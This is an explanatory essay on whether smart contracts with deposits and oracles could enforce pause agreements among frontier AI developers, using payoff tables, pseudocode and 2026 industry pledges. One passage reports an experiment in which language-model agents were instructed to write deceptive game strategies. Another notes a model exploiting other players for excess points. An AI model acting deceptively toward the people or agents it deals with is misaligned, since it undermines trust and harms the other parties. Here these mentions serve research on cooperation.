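# Smart contracts as a way to enforce agreements among AI developers

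## What smart contracts are and what AI developers have promised

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds digital assets and transfers them automatically once the conditions in its code come true. A blockchain, in turn, is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so that no single party can alter it alone. Most smart contracts in use handle loans, trades and other dealings in digital currency. The same mechanism could in principle hold competing AI companies to a promise, for instance a promise to put off their largest training runs. (A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Engineers count its size in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.)

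Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described the problem that a smart contract among AI developers would have to solve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom among AI companies and called for slower growth in the capabilities of their models, including Anthropic's. A developer that slows down alone may lose commercial advantage. Amodei tied his proposal to coordination, arguing that developers who slow down together gain time for safety work without sacrificing that advantage.

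### Why a shared wish to slow down may not be enough

A, B and C are three hypothetical frontier developers (companies building AI models at or near the most capable level). Each plans a very large training run but would rather spend six months on safety work first, provided the other two did the same. If A waits and B does not, A falls behind without delaying the risks from B's model. The table shows how good each outcome is for A, in invented units where higher is better.

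| | B and C both wait | B or C goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 | 0 |
| A goes ahead | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, A has no incentive to cheat if the others wait, because it gets 3 by waiting with them and only 2 by going ahead. But A has to guess what they will do. If p is the probability that B and C both wait, A's expected payoff is 3p from waiting and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from going ahead, so waiting is better only if p exceeds one half. Suppose A thinks each rival is 70 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the other. Then p is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and A goes ahead, even though it prefers a joint delay and thinks each rival more likely than not to honour one. B and C can reason in the same way.

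If the 2 in the table were a 4, the problem would be harder, because A would do best by going ahead while the others waited. Going ahead would be worth 1 + 3p and waiting only 3p, so reassuring A about B and C would not change its choice. Only a penalty would, and its size has to be calculated separately.

Outsiders cannot tell from public statements which version of the table applies to the real companies. After Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company in the first position would say this sincerely, but one in the second would also have good reason to say it and then go ahead anyway.

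This is a commitment problem, which also arises in everyday situations. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who blocks a lane while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let the cars behind pass if none of them would take the space, but everyone stays stuck because the other drivers can't make a believable promise to leave it. A commitment device is any arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible, so that others can rely on it. The paper lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as examples.

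### An escrow from funding to payout

Suppose a laboratory in Oslo wants to buy a microscope for $10,000 from a maker in Osaka. They have never dealt with each other, so the laboratory does not want to pay first and the maker does not want to ship first. Traditionally, a bank or a lawyer would hold the money in escrow until the microscope arrived, but with a smart contract, a program holds it instead.

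1. The laboratory and the maker agree on the terms, turn them into code and publish the program on a blockchain. The program has an address there, much like an account number.
2. The laboratory sends digital currency worth $10,000 to that address. From then on neither side can withdraw the money at will, because only the program's code can move it.
3. The maker adds $1,000 of its own as a deposit. A deposit consists of assets that a party locks in the contract and forfeits on a finding of breach. (The blockchain literature calls the deposit a stake and its loss slashing.)
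4. A courier, whom both sides named in the code, delivers the microscope and sends the program a message to that effect, signed with a cryptographic key that only the courier holds.
5. The program checks the signature and the date. If the message arrives within 30 days, the maker receives $11,000, which is the price plus its own deposit. If no message arrives, the laboratory can claim the $11,000 instead.

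Two features of the blockchain let the parties rely on the third and fifth steps. Many computers each hold a copy of the ledger, run the same code on the same data, and accept a new entry only when they agree on the result. They also record entries in batches, called blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it. Changing an old entry would invalidate all the later fingerprints, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. So the maker cannot quietly delete its deposit from the record, and the laboratory cannot take back its payment on day 12.

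The same design is why the escrow needs a courier. Since all the computers have to reach the same result, the program can use only data already on the ledger. It cannot open a web page or look inside a parcel. The courier acts as what the blockchain literature calls an oracle, a person, group or device that tells a smart contract what has happened outside the blockchain. The program checks only whether a message with a valid signature arrived in time, not whether the microscope was delivered. If the courier lies, or a thief steals the courier's key, the program pays the wrong party. The two sides don't need to trust a banker, but they still have to trust the courier.

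### The agreement among A, B and C

The three developers could make an arrangement like the one between the laboratory and the maker. A, B and C agree that for 180 days none of them will start a training run above 10^27 operations. Smaller runs may continue. Each company locks a deposit in a smart contract, and an oracle reports whether they comply. If the oracle reports no breach during the 180 days, each company gets its deposit back. If it reports that B has started a run above the limit, B loses its deposit. The companies still have to decide how large the deposits should be, who receives a forfeited one, and who or what serves as the oracle.

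Code is well suited to starting the agreement. The contract can accept deposits for, say, two weeks. If all three arrive in that time, the 180 days begin. If one is missing, the other companies can withdraw their deposits, and no one owes anything. A can therefore deposit first without risking being the only company under restraint. Because the order of deposits doesn't matter, the contract avoids the problem of who moves first, which usually defeats promises of the form "we will if you will."

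Verification (checking whether parties comply, as distinct from punishing those who do not) is a much larger part of this agreement than of the microscope sale. A courier with no interest in the sale can confirm whether the parcel reached Oslo. But a training run takes place in a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and the developer controls most of the records. The oracle would also have to establish that none of the three companies began such a run anywhere in half a year.

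### From vending machines to AI agents

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, introduced the term "smart contract" in the 1990s for a contract that enforces itself. He used the vending machine as a simple ancestor. It takes coins, hands over a drink and protects its contents well enough that breaking in is rarely worth the trouble. Szabo's idea lacked a ledger that no party controlled, and the first widely used blockchain, Bitcoin, did not appear until 2009. In 2014, while programmers were still preparing the first general-purpose blockchain for smart contracts, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro connected smart contracts with AI in an article called *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*.

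In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues included the subject in a wider research programme. They name commitment as one of four capabilities that cooperation requires, along with understanding, communication and institutions, and suggest that work on cryptography and trusted hardware may help with it. They also warn that parties that get better at cooperating can use the skill to shut others out, and that some of the capabilities involved are similar to those used for coercion. A pact among three leading developers would raise the suspicion that they were shutting others out, and competition authorities might well share it.

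In 2025 the proposal became more specific and shifted towards software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks in open-ended settings, such as buying goods online. Chan and colleagues argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as safe roads need traffic lights and speed cameras as well as trained drivers. They propose, among other tools, commitment devices that enforce commitments between agents. For example, agents that largely run a company could bind themselves to carry out certain tasks for agents elsewhere, much as companies make contracts. They say such devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

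Designs for agreements between AI agents do not carry over directly to agreements between the companies that build them. As Chan and colleagues note, an AI agent is not a legal entity, so somebody has to link it to a person or a corporation before anyone can hold it to account. A, B and C have an advantage here because they are already corporations, and can sign a document, own a deposit and appear in court.

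The other difference is that software can directly observe many of the agents' dealings, which consist of payments, files and access rights. The promise that A, B and C make is about the use of physical machines behind locked doors. A contract that works between two purchasing agents is therefore weak evidence that a contract between two developers would work.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, which is not about smart contracts, proposes a scheme in which frontier AI developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. Developers could in theory add a smart contract to such a scheme, with an oracle reporting the test results to it. They would all need to trust the oracle to run or read the tests.

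### What developers promised in 2026

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish commitments that one party makes alone from those that several make together, and unconditional commitments from conditional ones. Both distinctions help sort the pledges that frontier developers made in 2026.

The earliest promise, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, applied only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. The blogger had complained in June that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, since at least one rival would always refuse. The complaint is fair if the pledge stands alone, because it requires nothing of the company until somebody can show that the condition holds. But the pledge has the same form as the opening rule of the contract among A, B and C, where no deposit is at risk until all three have arrived. A contract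 would give the rivals a place and a deadline for accepting the offer, so if one of them declined, everybody would at least know which one.

In his September essay, Amodei pledged unconditionally that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators a standing place in its offices. These are independent assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called embedding them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. According to Outlook India, Altman said OpenAI would adopt the practice too.

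The rest of Amodei's plan called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and for governments to then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He conceded that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him nonetheless urging companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time.

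Supporters of the call to "pace" AI development meant somewhat different things by the word. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but Outlook India reports his view that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company could do exactly what Musk described and still break the agreement among A, B and C, which limits what a developer trains but not what it releases.

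Reputation is the main thing that holds Anthropic to its September pledge, and Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it is strongest when the leading company sets the example, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi responds to this admission by arguing that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and that even the highest safety standard reached in the first is still woefully inadequate.

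Even on Amodei's own account, the pressure works best on practices that job candidates, customers or journalists can see. They cannot see when a training run starts. A loss of reputation also has no fixed size or due date, unlike the loss of a deposit.

On 29 September, six executives made the broadest promise of the year by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

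The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length from the accord, which sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee oversees all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

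Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times notes that it has no legal force. The signatories left open the possibility that its terms might one day become law. The accord at first had no timetable, but on 3 December officials met the companies again and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies were to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls were to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same day.

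Those dates brought the accord closer to something code could enforce. An oracle could give a yes or no answer on whether a company has hired an auditor by the last day of the year, without seeing any trade secrets. It would be harder to determine whether the auditor is independent or competent. None of the four layers limits the size or timing of a training run, so a company could meet every date in the accord and still start a run of more than 10^27 operations.

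On 30 November, in the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports his explanation that Anthropic had decided to demand a higher standard of safety and alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for part of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

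This delay resembles in form what A, B and C agree to do, which is to stop the largest run while smaller ones continue. But in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the delay bound no one else. He also proposed legislation, including waiting periods before companies use new models to build their successors, and argued that only law could secure wide compliance. Altman and Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible ceilings on capability. Neither company offered the other a contract in these announcements.

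The Tech Trenches post asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Its author argues that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see pretraining begin. The author's one piece of indirect evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before listing its shares on 19 November. It told investors that the company had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author accepts that something was probably delayed. Securities law can punish a company for misdescribing a delay, but it does not oblige the company to keep waiting.

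The claim that nobody could check the dates also seems too strong. Amodei wrote in the same essay that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and a person with employee-like access could plausibly see both the earlier plan and the day pretraining starts. Whether that person may tell B and C depends on the terms of access.

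## Working out whether a penalty would keep developers to an agreement

Even if an embedded evaluator could tell B and C that A had broken its promise, A might still find it worth breaking. A penalty deters A only if A expects to lose more from the penalty than it would gain by cheating. The dollar amounts and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

This example leaves C aside for now and assumes that A and B face the harder version of their problem, in which each does best by going ahead while the other waits. The table gives their payoffs in billions of dollars, with A's first.

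| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| A goes ahead | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

A gets 10 more by going ahead, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and get 10 each, although they would have got 20 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now each company locks a $15 billion deposit. We assume for now that the oracle detects every breach and never reports a false one, and that forfeited deposits go to a fund neither company controls.

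| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 20, 20 | 0, 15 |
| A goes ahead | 15, 0 | −5, −5 |

Going ahead now leaves A worse off by 5 whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both wait. Any deposit above $10 billion would have the same effect. If both companies wait, they get their deposits back.

### How large the deposit has to be

A real oracle will miss some breaches and may blame an innocent company. Four quantities then matter:

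- G, the gain from cheating;
- D, the deposit;
- q, the probability that a company that cheats loses its deposit;
- f, the probability that an honest company loses its deposit.

A company that cheats can expect G − qD. One that complies can expect −fD, because it gains nothing extra and still runs a small risk of a wrongful penalty. Complying is at least as good when −fD ≥ G − qD, which rearranges to (q − f)D ≥ G. As long as q is larger than f, the deposit therefore has to satisfy

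D ≥ G / (q − f).

If G = $10 billion and f = 0.02, the deposit must be about $20.8 billion when q is 0.5 and $125 billion when q is 0.1. Wrongful penalties raise the required deposit because a company that may lose its money anyway has less reason to comply. If q and f are equal, the company is just as likely to be penalized whether or not it complies, so no deposit will deter it from cheating.

It is easy to overestimate q because it covers more than detection. Somebody has to notice the run, the oracle has to report it, and the program has to pay out before a court or a hacker stops it. If each of these steps works 80 per cent of the time, q is only about 0.51.

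Other losses can replace part of the deposit. If being found in breach would also cost a company $5 billion in lost customers and staff, the deposit can be $5 billion smaller, provided the other developers trust such a rough estimate.

G is the hardest number to estimate. Each company knows its own prospects best, and has a motive to understate them if a larger G means a larger deposit. G can also change during the 180 days. If a technical advance doubled the value of going first to $20 billion, the deposit needed at q = 0.5 would rise to about $41.7 billion, but the contract would hold only $20.8 billion.

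That is one reason to require more than the minimum deposit. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) adds that people may have reasons to cheat that the payoffs leave out, so honesty should beat the alternatives by a clear margin. In the example, a margin of $2 billion raises the deposit to $25 billion. But a company that expected the winner of the race to dominate the industry might estimate G to be higher than any deposit it could afford.

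### Whether anyone would join

A deposit large enough to deter violations may be too expensive to post. Even a company that intends to comply faces two costs. It may lose the deposit wrongly, which costs it fD on average, and it cannot use the money for 180 days. The table below gives amounts in billions of dollars and assumes that capital costs 10 per cent a year and that the contract pays no interest. Depositing assets that earn interest would lower the cost.

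| Chance that a cheat loses its deposit (q) | Deposit needed | Expected wrongful loss | Cost of locked capital | Total cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 20.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 43.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

In the first payoff table, a joint delay is worth $10 billion to each company, the difference between 20 and 10. Joining is worthwhile in every row, but in the last row the gain is small and the company must be able to find $125 billion. If q is below about 0.09, any deposit large enough to deter cheating costs more to post than the delay is worth. Better detection makes cheating less attractive and reduces what honest companies spend on posting a deposit.

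Paying forfeited deposits to the other members would offset some of these costs, but it would also give B and C a financial interest in accusing A. If that raised f, everyone would need a larger deposit.

A company can safely pay in first because the contract binds nobody until every named company has paid in. Without this opening rule, B in the two-company example could stay out of the contract and go ahead, leaving A with 0 instead of the 10 it would have had with no agreement.

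The rule also gives every named company a veto, which it can use to hold out for better terms. The rule does not make anyone join, either. If A expects B to decline, A loses nothing by declining too, so a contract can fail to take effect even if every company would like it to.

A company that isn't on the list can make the delay less valuable to the members. Suppose a fourth developer, X, never joins and uses the 180 days to take business worth $6 billion from each of the others. The delay is then worth only $4 billion to A, and the lowest workable q rises from about 0.09 to 0.19. Naming X in the contract would give it a veto, but leaving it out lets it benefit from the members' restraint. The members could add a clause that returns all deposits if X starts a run above 10^27 operations, but the oracle would then have to monitor a company that hasn't agreed to be monitored.

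### When each side can read the other's program

In theory, players can sometimes secure cooperation without a deposit by having programs act for them and letting each program read the others. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines it for games in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own program.

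In the simplest example, A and B both submit a one-line program that means "if the other program's text is identical to mine, wait; otherwise go ahead." The texts match, so both programs wait and each company gets 20. If A swaps in a program that always goes ahead, the texts no longer match, so B's program also goes ahead and A gets 10. A therefore has no reason to make the swap, even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma and nobody has posted any money.

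A stray space in either program's text would break this arrangement. Later researchers therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove a suitable property of the other side's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts results of this kind into a form that a computer can check. It also covers programs that can see each other only partially and take a threshold vote over several weighted hypotheses. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of proof code, and a proof checker verified every theorem.

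The idea depends on two assumptions. Each player must be able to see the program that the other will really run, and that program must determine what the player does. Code on a public blockchain can meet both assumptions for deposits, so the rule that no deposit is at risk until all three have arrived works much like a program equilibrium. But the smart contract does not control A's data centre, so A's managers can read the contract, approve of it and start the training run anyway. This is why the deposit and q still matter.

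Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models handle such games. They first asked models to read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent with nearly every name in the code scrambled.

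Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Some were told to maximize their score honestly, some to use deception, and some only to maximize their score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation in which successful types multiply, honest and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximize their score displaced both. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but did not make it the usual result. The games also had only two players, and each saw all of the other's code.

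### What models and experiments have found

The formal model closest to frontier AI comes from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). Two teams race for a large prize, and each needs a number of rounds to finish. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. A team that always skips them has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

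If the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that a reckless team loses its winnings. Two reckless teams finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so the pair does better by being careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. However, a careful team loses the prize to a reckless one, so caution spreads without outside help only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between them, both teams would gain if both were careful, but competition leads them to be reckless.

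Adding a retaliatory strategy, which starts out safe and then copies the other team's last move, did not make the race any safer. A likely reason is that the reckless team is already ahead by the time the other team responds. This finding counts against any agreement whose only penalty for cheating is that the other developers may race too.

A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), lets the teams promise to be safe before the race begins. The promise counts only if both teams make it. If one team then breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner that does so also loses some speed. The simulation has 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some refuse to promise and openly take risks, some promise and cheat, and some keep their promise and punish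 cheats.

Players who kept their word and punished cheats came to dominate when the risk was moderate and caution needed support, while open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low. The second result is desirable because, in the model, fast work is better for everyone at low risk, and punishing all risk-taking would have suppressed it. But cheats could survive when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat. A deposit avoids this problem, since B and C lose nothing when the program takes A's money.

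The favourable view of open risk-takers such as X depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. If it also hurt rivals or the public, caution would be better for everyone at lower levels of risk, and the freedom to stay outside the agreement would look less attractive.

Instead of using a penalty, the companies could give each other a share of their profits. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how large the share must be. In the first payoff table, A gains 10 by cheating and B loses 20. If each company gives the other a third of its profits, A keeps only 6.7 of its extra 10 and loses 6.7 as its share of B's lost 20, so it no longer gains by cheating. With a smaller share, cheating would still be profitable.

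In Willis and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each keep up to three quarters of their rewards. With three players who all affect one another equally, the limit is three fifths, and with ten it is one quarter. AI developers could use such an arrangement without finding out who started a training run, because a developer that cheats automatically bears part of the harm it does. But they would have to trust each other's financial accounts. Willis and colleagues also assume that the agreement is binding and that the players value the rewards as they would a common currency, but developers may not value being first to an important technology that way. Companies that each split 40 per cent of their profits between two rivals would also have less reason to compete on anything.

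*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies software agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between the agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. In the basic example, an agent gains 1 by defecting, but the contract transfers 1.5 from a defector to the other agent, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. The paper proves that, with a wide enough choice of contracts and a single proposer, self-interested agents will reach the best joint outcome in any game where everyone can see what is happening.

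The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups with contracts reached the best joint result at all three sizes, while agents trained separately without contracts did not. In Cleanup, a harder game, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. A standard learning method struggled there with four and eight agents, apparently because the agents could not work out early enough how each contract would affect them. Training agents on random contracts before letting any of them propose one gave better results. So agents may fail to find good terms even when nobody can break the contract.

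Language models can discuss terms in words, and some recent ones use contracts well. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games where self-interest conflicts with the common good. They told each model to maximize its own points. In the contract version, every model proposed a set of payments tied to the players' actions, the models voted, and they then played the game with the winning proposal. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates, the average results were:

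| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7 |
| New partners each round, with access to their record | 23 to 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70 |
| Contracts | 80 |

In theory, contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller version of the record can all support complete cooperation, so the large differences surprised the researchers. They also note that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. The models shared the gains unevenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so the excess came from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56, and the researchers say it was sometimes too nice.

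These results don't forecast what companies would do. The models and experiments can show that a set of incentives is sufficient, or expose a flaw in it, such as retaliation that comes too late, but they cannot provide values for G, q or f. In all four studies of penalties and transfers, the consequences follow automatically from what the players really did, which amounts to setting q at 1 and f at 0. Tying consequences to actual conduct is the part of the problem that A, B and C would find hardest. The language models were also told to maximize a score, whereas a company's directors answer to investors, staff and governments, and may disagree among themselves about what winning is worth.

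### The advantage of committing first

The theorem that Christoffersen and colleagues prove allows the agent that proposes the contract to choose terms that leave the others no better off than with no contract, and to keep the whole improvement for itself. If two or more agents can make proposals, the best joint outcome is no longer certain.

A could use a smart contract to take this advantage from B. Suppose both companies are ready to sign the pause, the deposit is large enough to keep them to it, and joining has no costs. Each would get $20 billion with the pause and $10 billion without it. Before signing, A locks $15 billion in a separate contract, which forfeits the money if A joins the pause without first receiving $9 billion from B. If B holds out for equal terms, A does better by refusing, because joining would leave it with only $5 billion. B therefore pays, since that leaves it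 with $11 billion instead of $10 billion, and A ends up with $29 billion. Without the separate contract, B could have refused to pay and waited for A to accept equal terms.

If B does the same thing at the same time, each company has made signing too expensive for itself unless the other pays it $9 billion, so there is no pause and both get 10.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own future options. Going first never hurts, since a player can always publish a contract that does nothing. In one example, the first player commits itself to an outcome that is ruinous for both players unless the second accepts a result worth 1 to the first and −1 to the second. A spoken threat to do this would not be credible, because the first player would not choose its own ruin when the time came. The contract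 removes that choice, so the second player does best to accept the loss.

The feature that makes A's promise to wait believable thus makes a threat believable too. B cannot always protect itself with a contract of its own, because A's contract can depend on B's and punish B for choosing the wrong one. The parties also cannot count on working out in advance what outcome a set of contracts will produce. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two contracts in games where every player sees every move. They also show that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so no efficient general method is known.

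A, B and C can reduce the danger by drafting the pause together, with the same terms and starting time for everyone. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting how much a contract can transfer, though they warn that this may lose some of the joint benefit. The three companies could also promise to make no side contracts. Anyone can read the code on a public blockchain, but that promise would be hard to check because the ledger need not show who is behind an address.

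It also would not bind X. Suppose X publishes a contract that pays A $12 billion if A starts a run above the limit. A's gain from cheating rises from $10 billion to $22 billion, and the deposit needed to deter cheating at q = 0.5 rises from $20.8 billion to $45.8 billion.

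## Writing a limit on AI development as a condition that code can test

A's deposit and X's $12 billion offer both depend on whether a run exceeds the limit. The companies' one-sentence promise leaves open whether a subsidiary of A counts as A, and whether A may finish a run it began the day before the pause. Whoever writes the program must settle these questions in advance instead of leaving people to argue about them when they come up.

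### From a sentence to a specification

The table shows one possible set of terms to fill the gaps, including the $25 billion deposit calculated above for an oracle that catches half of all breaches.

| Term | One possible version |
|---|---|
| Parties | A, B and C, with their subsidiaries and any contractor that trains models for them |
| Threshold | More than 10^27 operations in one training run |
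| Start | The day the last deposit arrives, if all three arrive within 14 days of publication |
| End | 180 days after the start, or earlier if a company forfeits its deposit |
| Evidence | A signed message from the oracle, naming the company and the date the run started |
| Challenge period | 30 days for the accused company to answer and for an appeals panel to rule |
| Penalty | The whole deposit, which goes to a fund that none of the three controls |
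| Exemptions | Runs that a company began before the start and listed in the contract |
| Exit | Only if all three companies sign |

In pseudocode, which is a program written loosely enough for people to read, the terms look like this:

```
Each company has its own state. All three share "start" and "end".

when a company pays in $25 billion within 14 days of publication:
    state = FUNDED

when all three companies are FUNDED:
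    every state = ACTIVE
    start = today
    end = today + 180 days

when the 14 days are over and a deposit is missing:
    return the deposits of the FUNDED companies
    their state = RELEASED

when the oracle signs "this company started a non-exempt run
above 10^27 operations between start and end",
and the company is ACTIVE, and today is no later than end + 60 days:
    state = CHALLENGED
    deadline = today + 30 days

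when a company is CHALLENGED:
    if the panel signs "confirmed" by the deadline:
        state = FORFEITED
        send the deposit to the fund
        end = today, unless end has already passed
    if the panel signs "rejected", or the deadline passes:
        state = ACTIVE

when all three companies sign "exit":
    end = today, unless end has already passed

when a company is ACTIVE and today is later than end + 60 days:
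    return the deposit
    state = RELEASED
```

Suppose B complies throughout. It pays its deposit three days after publication and becomes FUNDED. A and C pay within the next week, so all three become ACTIVE and the 180 days begin. Nobody reports B. Sixty days after that period ends, B gets its $25 billion back and becomes RELEASED. The extra 60 days give the oracle time to report a run that started on day 179 and was discovered later. At the earlier rate of 10 per cent a year, locking up the deposit for 240 days instead of 180 raises B's cost from about $1.2 billion to about $1.6 billion.

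On day 70, the oracle reports that A started a run above the limit on day 62, and A becomes CHALLENGED. A gives the panel records of its plan to stop the run at 8 × 10^26 operations. If the panel believes the records and signs "rejected", A becomes ACTIVE again. If it signs "confirmed" on day 90, the fund receives A's deposit. The contract then has nothing left to take from A, so the pause ends for B and C too. The program still holds the other two deposits for 60 days so that B, if it also cheated, can't withdraw its money as soon as the panel rules against A.

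A's defence exposes a flaw in the wording, because a run has only a planned size on the day it starts. The companies could instead define the breach as the moment a run's count passes 10^27, which doesn't depend on A's intentions. But then A could start a huge run on day 100 and pass the limit on day 181 without penalty.

In this version, A keeps its deposit if the panel fails to rule within 30 days, so a guilty company would gain by delaying or bribing the panel. This lowers q, the chance that a cheating company loses its deposit. If A instead lost its deposit when the panel missed the deadline, a slow panel could cost an innocent company $25 billion, which would raise f, the chance that an honest company loses its deposit.

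As in the microscope sale, the program checks only signatures and dates, so it doesn't count operations itself. Changing 10^27 to 10^20 would change what the oracle had to establish, but the rest of the program would run as before.

### Which promises suit code

The same program could therefore enforce almost any promise, as long as someone was willing to sign a message about it. Some promises require more judgement from that person than others.

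| Promise | What the oracle would report | What the companies could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor by 31 December | A signed contract and its date | Whether the auditor is independent |
| Release no new model before 1 March | Whether the public can use one | Whether a trial with 50 customers is a release |
| Train no model with more than 10^27 operations | A total from data-centre records | Which computations belong to the model |
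| Stop if a model scores above 60 per cent on a chosen test | The score | The prompts, tools and number of attempts allowed |
| Develop AI safely | An expert's opinion | Almost everything |

The program can check a deadline by itself because every block on the blockchain has a timestamp. Anyone with an account can check a public release. Checking a compute total requires access to private records, and a test score depends on how hard the testers try. If a model fails a task on its first attempt and solves it on the tenth, the contract has to specify which attempt counts.

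A duty to develop AI safely comes closest to what the companies want from one another, but the code could only carry out an expert's verdict on whether a company had met it. That might be acceptable if all three companies trusted the expert as they would an ordinary arbitrator.

### Promises that depend on a capability

An if-then commitment is meant to tie a developer's duty more directly to the danger. Holden Karnofsky gives the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deploying or developing the model if the safeguards are not ready. Companies that disagree about how soon X will arrive can still sign such a commitment, because it requires no safeguards until a model has X.

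In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire (the capability that triggers the duty) is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

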